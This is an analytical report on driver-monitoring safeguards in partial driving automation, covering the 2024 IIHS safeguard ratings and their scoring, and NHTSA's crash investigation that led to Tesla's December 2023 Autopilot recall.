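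### Does letting go of the wheel cancel the benefit?

Carmakers often introduce gaze monitoring together with permission to drive hands-free. Critics can argue that this permission offsets the camera's benefit, because it encourages drivers to relax and leaves their hands further from the wheel. The Super Cruise survey fits this view, as does the finding that Cadillac drivers took over faster when they had a hand on the wheel. The NTSB adds an argument from a 2024 paper by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura. If the driver can easily steer along with the automation, the car holds its lane a little less precisely. The driver notices this and relies on the automation less, but this benefit disappears when nobody is holding the wheel.

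The objection is to hands-free driving rather than to cameras, since a carmaker can monitor the driver's eyes and still require hands on the wheel. On roads that Ford has not approved for hands-free use, BlueCruise monitors gaze and also warns the driver after 15 seconds without torque on the wheel. The two checks fail in different circumstances, so each can catch some drivers the other would miss.

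Requiring both cameras and wheel checks might not have saved anyone in the two crashes. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, BlueCruise twice asked the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and each time it detected torque within two seconds. He could have done the same again and gone back to the map. The Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting her forearms on the wheel, which might have satisfied a torque check. Both crashes exposed faults in how the software interpreted gaze, which a hands-on rule would not have fixed.

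Ford may already have data that would help measure how taking their hands off the wheel affects drivers' attention. BlueCruise uses the same camera in its hands-on and hands-free modes, and one of Ford's data programmes records the mode and any eyes-off-road alerts on approved highways. The company could compare how often drivers trigger these alerts in each mode on the same stretches of road. Drivers who choose the hands-on mode there may differ from those who don't, and a driver looking at a phone held at the top of the wheel would trigger no alert in either mode. Even so, the comparison would cover far more driving than the field studies, which had only a few dozen volunteers.

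## What did the IIHS ratings of 2024 test, and what did they find?

On 12 March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in Level 2 systems. It tested 14 systems from nine carmakers and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), Harkey called the results worrying but said carmakers could fix some of the faults with a simple software update.

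IIHS (2022) announced the programme in January 2022 and expected the first results that year, though a shortage of new vehicles made the timing uncertain. The ratings came out in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that IIHS was trying to fill a "regulatory void", because NHTSA had not set standards for these systems. NHTSA said it welcomed the research and would review the report.

### How IIHS tests a car

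IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) sets out the protocol's seven categories. Driver monitoring, attention reminders and emergency procedures deal directly with attention. Automated lane changes, restarting after a stop and cooperative steering deal with how involved the driver stays. The last category, safety features, covers seat belts, automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention.

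IIHS runs nearly every test three times and counts only the worst result. Between most runs the driver gets out, locks the car and starts it again, which clears any lockout from the previous run.

Counting the worst run penalises cars that respond inconsistently. A car that gives its alert in time on 90% of occasions would pass all three runs 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and one that does so on half of occasions would pass all three 12.5% of the time.

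IIHS otherwise tests under easy conditions, on flat, straight roads in daylight and good weather, at the speed limit or at 45 mph on a test track. Engineers adjust the seat and steering wheel to give the camera a clear view of the driver, who wears no sunglasses in tests that depend on eye tracking. A good result is therefore little evidence of how well the camera works when the driver wears dark glasses or the sun is low.

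Some results also depend on information from the carmaker. IIHS asks the carmaker whether the car calls for help and whether it locks the driver out. For systems that work only on approved roads, the carmaker must verify several other results, including those for attention reminders and seat belts.

### Eyes, head and hands

The driver-monitoring tests vary the position of the driver's eyes, head and hands, and the car has 15 seconds to give an alert in each. In the first, the driver keeps both hands on the wheel and faces forward but looks down at the centre of the steering wheel. In the second, the driver also lowers the head. In the third, the driver watches the road while holding a phone-sized foam block in both hands.

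A wheel sensor alone cannot pass the first two tests, because the driver's hands stay on the wheel. The third test requires more than tracking the head and eyes, because the driver is looking at the road. It is therefore hard for hands-free systems, which have to distinguish a driver whose hands are empty from one who is holding something. For cars that monitor hands through the wheel, a further test measures whether the system detects an attempt to deceive that sensor.

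IIHS also checks what happens when something blocks the camera or covers the driver's face. The automation should not start, or should give an alert within five seconds if it does. If the camera loses its view while the automation is on, the car should give an alert within ten seconds.

The IIHS rates a system's driver monitoring as good if it monitors the driver's eyes, head and hands, acceptable if it monitors two of the three, marginal if it monitors one, and poor if it monitors none.

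### Reminders and emergencies

To test the reminders, the driver looks down, picks up the foam block and ignores everything the car does. For a good rating, the car must combine two types of alert, such as a message and a chime, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. By the 20-second mark, it must either add a third type, such as a vibration or a pulse of the brakes, or begin an emergency slowdown.

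To be rated acceptable, a car must complete the same steps within 15 and 30 seconds. A car that combines two types of alert within 15 seconds but doesn't complete the second step within 30 is rated marginal, and one that doesn't combine two types within 15 seconds is rated poor. At 70 mph, a car travels 313 metres in 10 seconds and 626 metres in 20.

Either a camera or a steering-wheel sensor can start the sequence of reminders, because the driver in this test is looking away from the road with both hands off the wheel. A car with no camera could earn a good rating for reminders if its wheel sensor triggered them soon enough.

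If the driver still does not respond, IIHS wants three things from the car:

- It begins slowing within 35 seconds of the driver's disengagement, either to a stop or to no more than 10 mph.
- It sends a call for help to the emergency services or a staffed help centre.
- It locks the driver out of the automation until the next time the car starts.

A system that does all three earns a good rating for emergency procedures, and each omission costs one grade.

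### Staying involved in the driving

IIHS rates lane changes only as good or poor. A system is rated good if the driver starts or confirms each lane change with a deliberate action, such as using the turn signal, and poor if it changes lanes on its own.

The restarting tests check whether adaptive cruise control moves the car by itself after a stop in traffic. In one, the car waits two minutes behind another vehicle, which then drives away. In the other, the driver looks down during a stop of at least ten seconds. The car should stay stopped in both cases, because the driver may not have noticed a pedestrian stepping in front of it.

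To test cooperative steering, the driver gently moves the car to within 30 cm of a lane line, holds it there for five seconds and lets go. The rating is good if lane centering stays on throughout. If it pauses and returns by itself within three seconds, the rating is acceptable when the car makes the change clear and marginal when it doesn't. If the driver has to switch it back on, the rating is poor.

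The safety-features category has six tests. Two check whether the automation will start for a driver who isn't wearing a seat belt, and whether it alerts a driver who unbuckles later. The other four check whether a driver can use the automation with automatic emergency braking or lane departure protection off, or switch either of them off during the drive. A system is rated good if it passes all six tests and poor if it passes fewer than four.

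### From seven grades to one

IIHS converts each grade into demerits and adds them up. A total of up to 9 is good, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and 50 or more poor. The maximum is 160. A good grade adds no demerits, and lower grades add these:

| Category | If poor | If marginal | If acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety features | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Monitoring, reminders and emergency procedures (each) | 30 | 15 | 5 |
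| Cooperative steering | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Restarting after a stop | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Automated lane changes | 5 | – | – |

IIHS lists the grades for every system on its ratings page, so anyone can work out the totals. Four of them show how differently systems can lose points:

| Category | Lexus Teammate | GM Super Cruise | Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Ford BlueCruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 15 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
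| Attention reminders | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Emergency procedures | 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Automated lane changes | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Restarting after a stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperative steering | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| **Total** | **21** | **46** | **50** | **73** |
| **Overall rating** | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor | Poor |

Nissan's hands-free ProPILOT Assist 2.0 missed a marginal rating by one point. It would have earned that rating with a score one grade higher in driver monitoring, reminders or emergency procedures. Only four points separate it from Super Cruise, so the difference between their overall ratings means very little.

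BlueCruise lost 50 of its 73 points on safety features. Eight of the 14 systems received a poor grade for safety features, which is enough to make the overall rating poor however well the car monitors its driver.

### The results

The table below separates the three categories about attention, which carry up to 90 demerits, from the other four, which carry up to 70.

| System | Attention categories | Other categories | Total | Overall rating |
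|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | 20 | 1 | 21 | Acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | 35 | 10 | 45 | Marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | 30 | 16 | 46 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | Poor |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | 50 | 15 | 65 | Poor |
| Ford Lane Centering Assist | 20 | 50 | 70 | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | 20 | 53 | 73 | Poor |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Steering Assist | 50 | 50 | 100 | Poor |
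| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | 40 | 70 | 110 | Poor |
| Lexus Lane Tracing Assist | 90 | 30 | 120 | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | 75 | 50 | 125 | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | 65 | 65 | 130 | Poor |
| Genesis Lane Following Assist | 90 | 50 | 140 | Poor |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | 90 | 53 | 143 | Poor |

No system earned a good rating for driver monitoring, and eight were rated poor. The two Ford systems did best. They alerted the driver immediately when something covered the camera or the driver's face, but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else.

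Four of the 14 systems were rated good for their reminders and three acceptable. The other seven did not combine two types of alert within 15 seconds. Teammate gave a visual and audible alert after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Nissan's hands-on system gave two types of alert after about six seconds, but it pulsed the brakes at around 21 seconds, about a second too late for a good rating.

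Super Cruise was the only system with all three emergency procedures. Both Genesis systems and Lexus Lane Tracing Assist had none, so a driver who slept through the warnings would have got no further help from the car.

Most systems did well at keeping the driver involved. Only Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Beta) changed lanes without any action by the driver, and only Super Cruise and the two Tesla systems switched off lane centering when the driver steered. Seven systems passed both restarting tests.

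Results for safety features were much worse. Volvo's system switched off without an alert when the driver unbuckled, started even when lane departure prevention was off, and stayed on when the driver turned that feature off during the drive. Those three failures were enough for a poor rating and 50 demerits. The Genesis systems failed all six tests and also received 50 demerits.

Harkey argued that the fixes were readily available, because at least one system had performed well in each category. The scores support this, since a car that combined the best result from every category would have only five demerits, all for driver monitoring, and would earn a good rating overall. But a software update could not add eye tracking to the Mercedes-Benz, which had no driver-monitoring camera.

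### How a car with a camera can be poor at monitoring

A car gets credit for monitoring the eyes or head only if it also passes both blocked-camera tests and at least one covered-face test. A car that detects every downward glance therefore gets no credit for doing so if it fails to give an alert when the camera can't see the driver. It can then get credit only for monitoring the hands, and a hands-free system doesn't get that credit if it can't tell when the driver's hands are full.

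IIHS rated BMW's driver monitoring marginal. The system detected when the driver's hands were off the wheel, but it did not react when something covered the camera lens or the driver's face. The Mercedes-Benz system, which had no driver-monitoring camera, also detected when hands were off the wheel and earned the same rating.

IIHS rated Super Cruise poor for driver monitoring but good for reminders. In the reminder test, the system must have detected within ten seconds that the driver was looking down or had busy hands. It almost certainly did this by tracking the eyes or head, since it allows hands-free driving and earned no credit for monitoring hands. The poor rating most likely came from the checks for a blocked camera or covered face, though IIHS did not say in its announcement which monitoring tests Super Cruise failed.

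IIHS tested two Nissan systems in the same model, and they seem to show the other half of the rule. The hands-on version was rated marginal for driver monitoring, and the hands-free version was rated poor. A hands-on system can earn the credit for monitoring hands with a wheel sensor, while a hands-free system has to watch what the hands are doing.

IIHS has good reason to care about a blocked camera. In a hands-free car, the camera may be the only thing monitoring the driver, and it can be blocked by accident as well as through misuse. But the rule also penalises a car that switches to its wheel sensor without alerting the driver. The driver's hands are on the wheel in the blocked-camera test, so such a car would give no alert and would lose its credit for monitoring the eyes and head. That is harsh on a reasonable design, though IIHS could reply that the driver should know when half of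 the monitoring has stopped working.

A poor grade for monitoring can therefore mean either that a car hardly monitors the driver or that it tracks the driver's gaze well until something blocks the view. AAA's timings suggest that Tesla's Autopilot was closer to the first case, at least in monitoring hands. AAA's Model 3 took more than twice the 15 seconds that IIHS allows, though it may have run different software.

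### What the overall rating hides

On attention alone, the two Ford systems did as well as Teammate, with 20 demerits each. The overall ratings don't show this, because Teammate was rated acceptable and both Ford systems poor. The poor rating also covers totals from 50 to 143 demerits, and a system with 50 is much more like the marginal systems than the Genesis ones.

IIHS has a reasonable case for weighting safety features so heavily. It has measured large benefits from automatic emergency braking, which Mueller says halves rear-end crashes when combined with forward collision warning. It has found no such benefit from partial automation. Jessica Jermakian, its senior vice president of vehicle research, repeated in a June 2026 interview for Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the data show no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centering. A car therefore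 deserves a low score if it lets its driver use partial automation with automatic emergency braking turned off.

The weighting makes less sense for someone who wants to know which cars keep drivers attentive. Being able to turn off lane departure prevention has little to do with whether the car detects that a driver is reading a message. The grades for monitoring, reminders and emergency procedures are more useful for that purpose than the overall rating.

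### How the carmakers replied

Ford was the most openly critical. It told Fox Business (*Tesla Autopilot, similar automated driving systems rated 'poor' by safety group*) that it disagreed with the findings but would consider the feedback for future updates. It also said it had worked closely with IIHS since launching BlueCruise in 2021. Ford gave no reason for the disagreement in its statement, although it could fairly have cited its results for monitoring and reminders.

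General Motors replied that it offers Super Cruise to make driving more enjoyable and does not present it as safety equipment, according to CleanTechnica's *IIHS Gives Poor Rating To Automated Driving Systems From Tesla* (2024). CleanTechnica remarked that the company's advertising seemed to suggest otherwise. IIHS also regards partial automation as a convenience, and wants safeguards because a convenience can make drivers less attentive, so GM's statement does not rebut the ratings.

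Mercedes-Benz pointed out that the tests assess safeguards against misuse, not how well the driver assistance itself performs, and said it took the findings very seriously. Nissan said it was evaluating the results and would keep working with IIHS.

Mercedes-Benz is right about what the tests cover. When IIHS announced the programme in 2022, it said that the ratings would not consider how well a car's cameras and radar identify obstacles. The ratings therefore measure a system's safeguards, not how well it avoids hitting a stopped car.

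### Design, behaviour and crashes

The ratings measure how a car responds to a test driver following a script, not how owners behave. In the reminder test, the driver has one long lapse of attention and never responds to the alerts, but the volunteers in the month-long Tesla study responded to almost all their reminders at the first stage. Such drivers rarely encounter the later alerts, the slowdown or the lockout, which account for much of the score.

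IIHS also requires a lockout only after the emergency slowdown has begun. A car loses no points if it lets a driver look away dozens of times, as long as the driver responds promptly to each alert. In 2022, AAA had already recommended closing this gap, and IIHS field studies published after the ratings showed that drivers readily learn to use it.

The ratings cover the model and year of both cars in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, and IIHS published them nine days after the second crash. BlueCruise shared the highest grade for driver monitoring and received a good grade for reminders, but the NTSB concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes.

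In the IIHS protocol, the test driver looks down continuously and holds the block low, in front of the centre of the wheel. The San Antonio driver, by contrast, kept glancing up, and the Philadelphia driver probably held a phone in her view of the road. A car can earn full marks for reminders without detecting either kind of distraction.

Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but did not brake, so the category in which BlueCruise lost most of its points was not decisive in these crashes. A Mach-E that passed all six safety-feature tests would have scored 23, an acceptable rating, and could have crashed in the same way.

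The ratings are still useful, though more for identifying weak safeguards than for proving that strong ones work. A car that gives no reminder for 40 seconds will miss lapses that a car with a four-second reminder would interrupt, even if nobody has measured how many crashes the earlier reminder prevents.

IIHS has checked some of its older ratings against real crashes. For example, drivers of cars rated good in the original side-impact test are 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor (IIHS, 2025). IIHS cannot yet make this comparison for its safeguard ratings because no system has earned a good rating.

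Even with more good systems, researchers would need better crash data. According to an IIHS article on its crash research, insurance claims collected by its partner organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, do not show whether the automation was on when a car crashed. Police-reported crash data had the same gap when IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino examined them. A study that counted every crash of equipped cars would mostly measure driving with the automation off.

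### What has changed since 2024

IIHS expected rapid improvement and said it might adjust the ratings in response to software updates. In January 2026, its ratings page still listed the original 14 systems, with the same overall results and no re-tests. None of the systems was from a model year later than 2024.

The page's list of requirements for a good rating contained one apparent change, a rule that drivers must not be able to use the automation above 80 mph. The March 2024 protocol has no test of maximum speed and no demerits for one, and IIHS's 2022 list of requirements did not mention a limit. The newer list also left out the 2022 list's item on seat belts, although the protocol still tests them.

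IIHS does not seem to have published a revised protocol to go with the new item. The ratings page linked to Version I, from March 2024. IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information* also listed Version I as current in February 2026, and in June IIHS's *Future test programs and supplemental information* included no draft of a second version. The speed limit may be a sign of a revision, but IIHS has published no rule for scoring it. The limit would not have applied to the two BlueCruise crashes, since both cars were travelling below 80 mph.

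The programme has also had a low profile. IIHS's October 2025 overview of its ratings covered crash tests, headlights, seat belt reminders and child-seat anchors, but left out the partial automation safeguards. Mueller's own overview of driver assistance, which cites research from as late as 2026, says the ratings began in 2024 and mentions no later round.

IIHS relies on publicity and repeated ratings to influence carmakers. After it began rating seat belt reminders in 2022, the share of models with a good rating rose from 16% for that model year to nearly three-quarters for 2025, according to IIHS (2025). Other pressures may have contributed, but carmakers had a new result to aim for each year. By contrast, a carmaker that improved its attention reminders in 2025 received no new safeguard rating.

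IIHS may yet add that incentive. It plans to include driver attention systems in the requirements for Top Safety Pick+, its highest award, along with technology that discourages speeding and impaired driving. It expects to add several such features by 2030 or sooner, beginning with speed assistance. Its announcement describes attention systems as a guard against distraction and drowsiness in general, and does not say whether the safeguard ratings will count.

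IIHS tested Tesla software version 2023.7.10, which predated the recall of December 2023, so the ratings cannot show whether the recall improved Autopilot's monitoring. Even if the recall had earned Autopilot good grades for both monitoring and reminders, that would have lowered its total from 130 to 70, which is still poor.

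## Why was Tesla's Autopilot recalled in December 2023?

Tesla recalled Autopilot after NHTSA concluded that the system's checks on the driver were too weak for the amount of driving it took over. The recall covered all 2,031,220 Model S, X, 3 and Y cars built up to 7 December 2023 with any version of Autopilot, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed its investigation. Owners kept Autopilot and received a software update that added stricter checks. Tesla agreed to the recall without accepting NHTSA's analysis.

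### From single crashes to a pattern

The NTSB had been partly blaming Autopilot's design for crashes since its report on the 2016 crash near Williston, Florida. The Tesla hit the side of a truck turning across the highway. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla's driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, and said that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

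NHTSA investigated Tesla after the same crash and, in 2017, found no defect in the car's crash avoidance systems. In its tests, automatic emergency braking did not respond effectively to crossing traffic in either the Tesla or a comparable Mercedes.

The NTSB reached similar conclusions about two crashes in 2018. It named Autopilot's design, which had allowed the driver to disengage from driving, as part of the probable cause of the Culver City crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* describes a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in which Autopilot steered a Model X towards a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. A phone game had probably distracted the driver, and the NTSB listed the car's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" as a contributing cause.

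In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. By August 2019, all but Tesla had replied. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate Autopilot for safety defects.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot, PE21-020, in August 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at scenes where emergency crews were already working. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked by emergency lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. The evaluation covered an estimated 765,000 cars and was opened partly to assess how Tesla monitored and enforced drivers' engagement.

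### Hands on the wheel in the last second

In June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which covered an estimated 830,000 cars. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), investigators had dropped one of the original crashes, in which the parked vehicle was out of traffic with its lights off, and added six others, for a total of sixteen.

In the crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 70 mph, a car travels 250 metres in that time. A collision warning came on in most of the crashes, but only just before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, far too late for a driver to take over.

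Eleven of the sixteen cars recorded more detailed data. None of their drivers braked or swerved between five and two seconds before impact, yet all eleven cars had detected hands on the wheel. NHTSA says that nine of the eleven cars gave no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before the crash, but also that only two drivers received one in the last five minutes. These statements are hard to reconcile, but either way, most of these drivers had been satisfying the car's checks.

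NHTSA found the same pattern when it looked beyond emergency scenes. It examined 191 crashes closely and excluded 85 because of outside factors, such as another driver's actions, or inconclusive information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be that the driver did not intervene or did so ineffectively. In about a quarter, it appeared to be the use of Autopilot in conditions where the owner's manual warned of limitations, such as on city streets or in snow. In 37 of the 43 crashes with detailed logs (86%), the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

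The figure of 37 out of 43 is limited as evidence because a driver who looks up and grabs the wheel half a second before a crash would also have hands on it in the last second. The data from the eleven emergency-scene crashes are stronger evidence because they show detected hands together with several seconds of inaction and very few reminders.

NHTSA said in the same document that even if these drivers were misusing the car, that would not rule out a defect, particularly when the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable. A Level 2 system relies on the driver to supervise it, so NHTSA regarded helping the driver supervise well as part of the system's function.

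### The 956 crashes

NHTSA published its full crash analysis in April 2024, four months after the recall. It had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on. For the first 446, investigators studied crash recorders, data logs and video from the cars' cameras. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

| Type of crash | Jan 2018 – Aug 2022 | Aug 2022 – Aug 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
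|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of traction | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Inadvertent steering override | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Outside these groups | 195 | 294 | 489 | 16 |
| **Total** | **446** | **510** | **956** | **29** |

More than half of the crashes therefore did not count as evidence against Autopilot. Another vehicle was at fault in 165 of them, and NHTSA had too little information to assess 131. A further 81 were unrelated to the investigation or happened when Autopilot was not fully on. Another 75 involved Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, and NHTSA labelled the last 37 only as "other".

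The frontal crashes are the most relevant to driver monitoring, and they killed 14 people. NHTSA also reports 49 injuries from them, but in its table that number covers only the first 143 crashes, so the total number of injuries is probably higher.

The loss-of-traction crashes are weaker evidence about driver attention, because a car that slides on a wet road can leave its lane almost immediately, and even an alert driver may not regain control in time. NHTSA's main complaint about these crashes was that Autopilot stayed available in conditions where Tesla advised against using it. In the override crashes, the driver's steering seems to have switched off Autosteer while the cruise control kept running.

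### How long the hazard was in view

For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the first batch, NHTSA could estimate how long an engaged driver would have been able to see the hazard before impact. It did not publish the cars' speeds, so the distances below assume a steady 70 mph.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | 313 m or more |
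| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 156 to 313 m |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | 63 to 156 m |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Less than 63 m |

A driver at 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 110 metres to stop. At a constant 70 mph, the car covers that distance in 3.5 seconds. In the 59 crashes where the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, an attentive driver could therefore have stopped well before reaching it. Some drivers in the two-to-five-second group could also have stopped, and others could have slowed down or steered around the hazard. A driver with less than two seconds could at best have made the crash less severe.

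These times somewhat overstate how long drivers had to react, because a distant vehicle is visible before a driver can tell that it has stopped. Even so, few drivers seem to have used the time they had. In 135 crashes for which NHTSA could establish the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. At least 60% of drivers must be in both groups, since the percentages add up to 160%.

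One of the crashes closely resembled the one in Williston seven years earlier. In July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, and someone died. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. In another crash, in March 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed in North Carolina hit a child getting off a school bus.

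NHTSA concluded that drivers were not engaged enough and that Autopilot's warnings did not keep them engaged, even though the drivers had met Tesla's monitoring criteria. The timings fit that conclusion, but they do not show where anyone was looking. Some drivers may have been on their phones, and others may have watched the obstacle and waited for the car to brake, as drivers did on the Volvo test track. A better reminder might have helped a driver who was reading a message, but probably not one who was watching the road and trusted the car too much.

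### Weak checks on a capable system

Many carmakers relied on torque sensors, so NHTSA needed to explain why it considered Autopilot defective. It cited a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority", where control authority is roughly how firmly the system takes charge of the car. NHTSA argued that drivers became confident in Autopilot because it was easy to switch on and took firm control, and that its checks then did too little to hold their attention. It said this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to do and what it could do.

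NHTSA's argument depends on a comparison with other carmakers, twelve of which it had sent questions to in 2021. It also tested some of their cars. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing a weak engagement system with permissive automation. It also argued that Autopilot could discourage drivers from getting involved because it switched off lane centering when they steered, unlike the other systems NHTSA tested.

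The IIHS ratings support only part of this. In the three categories about attention, Autopilot did poorly before the recall, but Volvo's Pilot Assist, both Genesis systems and Lexus Lane Tracing Assist did worse. Super Cruise also switched off lane centering when the driver steered, but NHTSA does not name the cars it tested, so it may not have tested one with Super Cruise.

These ratings do not refute the mismatch argument, which is about weak checks combined with capable automation. A driver has less reason to relax in a car whose lane centering needs frequent help. But NHTSA published no measurements of control authority and no results for individual rivals, so outsiders cannot check how much Tesla differed from the rest of the industry.

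NHTSA also objected to the name. It said "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other carmakers generally use words such as "assist", "sense" or "team". The evidence that the name has this effect is mixed. In the IIHS survey described earlier, users of Super Cruise were more comfortable than users of Autopilot with treating their cars as self-driving. The Culver City driver, who hit a parked fire truck, told the NTSB that "Autopilot" was an inaccurate name because the car did not fully drive itself, so a more modest name might not have helped him.

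### What the crash counts leave open

NHTSA had no complete list of Autopilot crashes. Tesla's cars can report a crash over the mobile network, but the company mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag, a seat belt pretensioner or a similar device. The car also needs a signal and an undamaged antenna. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes, and it identified Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had missed.

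Tesla's crash count is hard to compare with its rivals' because most of the other carmakers that NHTSA asked learn of crashes mainly when customers file claims, so they probably miss even more of them than Tesla does. A higher count for Tesla could partly reflect better reporting. NHTSA said better reporting did not fully explain the difference, but it gave no figures. It said it had also relied on the circumstances of the crashes.

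Among the crashes that NHTSA assigned to its three main types, the share of frontal collisions fell from 57% in the first batch to 31% in the second, while the share involving loss of traction rose from 21% to 43%. NHTSA said the second analysis led to similar conclusions. But the change may mean that these shares depend on how investigators found the crashes, so they are a poor guide to which type is most common on the road.

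A larger gap is that NHTSA did not calculate a crash rate per mile driven with Autopilot, or compare the crashes with those in similar cars under manual control. The data do not include drivers who looked up and braked in time. The finding that 82% braked late or not at all therefore describes only people who crashed, and some of the same failures would appear in any collection of frontal crashes. When NHTSA later investigated the remedy, it asked Tesla for mileage with and without Autopilot going back to January 2021, which could help in calculating a rate.

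The lack of a crash rate matters less for a recall than for judging Autopilot's overall safety. NHTSA argued that Tesla's checks let inattentive drivers keep using Autopilot and that avoidable crashes were a foreseeable result. It did not need to show that Autopilot crashes more often than human drivers do. Dozens of crashes in which a hazard was clearly visible for five seconds or more are good evidence for NHTSA's argument, but they cannot show how many of the crashes better monitoring would have prevented.

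### Tesla's position

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla on 16 October 2023, and the two met several times until 4 December. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed on 12 December, says the company decided on the recall on 5 December to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla calls the recall voluntary, though it also writes in the report's chronology that the meetings covered "expectations to address the agency's concerns through a voluntary recall".

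Tesla conceded more in the report's description of the defect, which says that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It estimated that 100% of the recalled cars have the defect. NHTSA later wrote that its own analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". That is fair to the wording of the defect but leaves out Tesla's objection, since Tesla had not agreed that its controls caused the crashes.

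Tesla argued publicly that drivers are responsible and that Autopilot makes them safer. It made this argument on 11 December, the day before it filed the recall, in a post on X that it later republished as *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024). The post responded to a Washington Post article about Autopilot crashes. Tesla wrote that the newspaper had used "instances of driver misuse" to suggest that the system was the problem. It also said that it monitored drivers through both steering torque and a camera, and had kept improving these checks.

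Its main example was a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot ran a stop sign. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph, but the driver was pressing the accelerator to hold 60 mph, and a message warned him that the cruise control would not brake. He later testified that he was "highly aware" that driving safely was still his responsibility. This is strong evidence against the claim that he misunderstood who was in charge, but it answers NHTSA less well, because a driver can know that he must supervise the car and still fail to do it.

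Tesla also reported that, in the last quarter of 2022, it recorded one crash for every 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use and one for every 1.40 million miles without it. It gave the US average as one crash for every 652,000 miles. But Autosteer is meant for controlled-access highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so part of the difference comes from where people use Autopilot.

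The comparison with the national average has another problem. NHTSA says Tesla's published rates typically count only crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, while the national figure appears to include milder ones. If 18% of the crashes in the national figure involved an airbag, the average would be one such crash every 3.6 million miles, and Autopilot's advantage would shrink from a factor of 7.4 to about 1.3. This conversion is crude, since it would also make Teslas without Autopilot look much worse than the average car, but it shows how strongly the result depends on what counts as a crash.

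Even a perfect comparison would not settle the dispute over driver monitoring, because a system could reduce crashes overall and still allow some that stricter monitoring would prevent.

### The five changes

The remedy was software that Tesla sent to the cars over the air. In its letter to Tesla of May 2024, NHTSA lists five parts, each paired with a problem from the investigation:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
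|---|---|
| Mode confusion | An option to switch on Autopilot with a single pull of the control stalk |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls off the highway |
| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers may disengage later in the drive | A one-week suspension after repeated forced disengagements |
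| Alerts are too small and easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the central screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

With single-pull activation, the optional setting mentioned earlier, overriding the steering cancels cruise control as well as Autosteer. Cars already on the road kept double-pull activation unless their owners changed the setting.

The second change leaves Autopilot available off the highway. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It noted that Tesla had responded to the Williston crash by varying the timing of its hands-off alerts by road type. The recall likewise increased driver monitoring on unsuitable roads but still allowed Autopilot there.

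The earlier field study of 16 Tesla owners supports the third change. The owners let go of the wheel more as soon as they switched Autopilot on, and a check triggered only by a long lapse would miss this.

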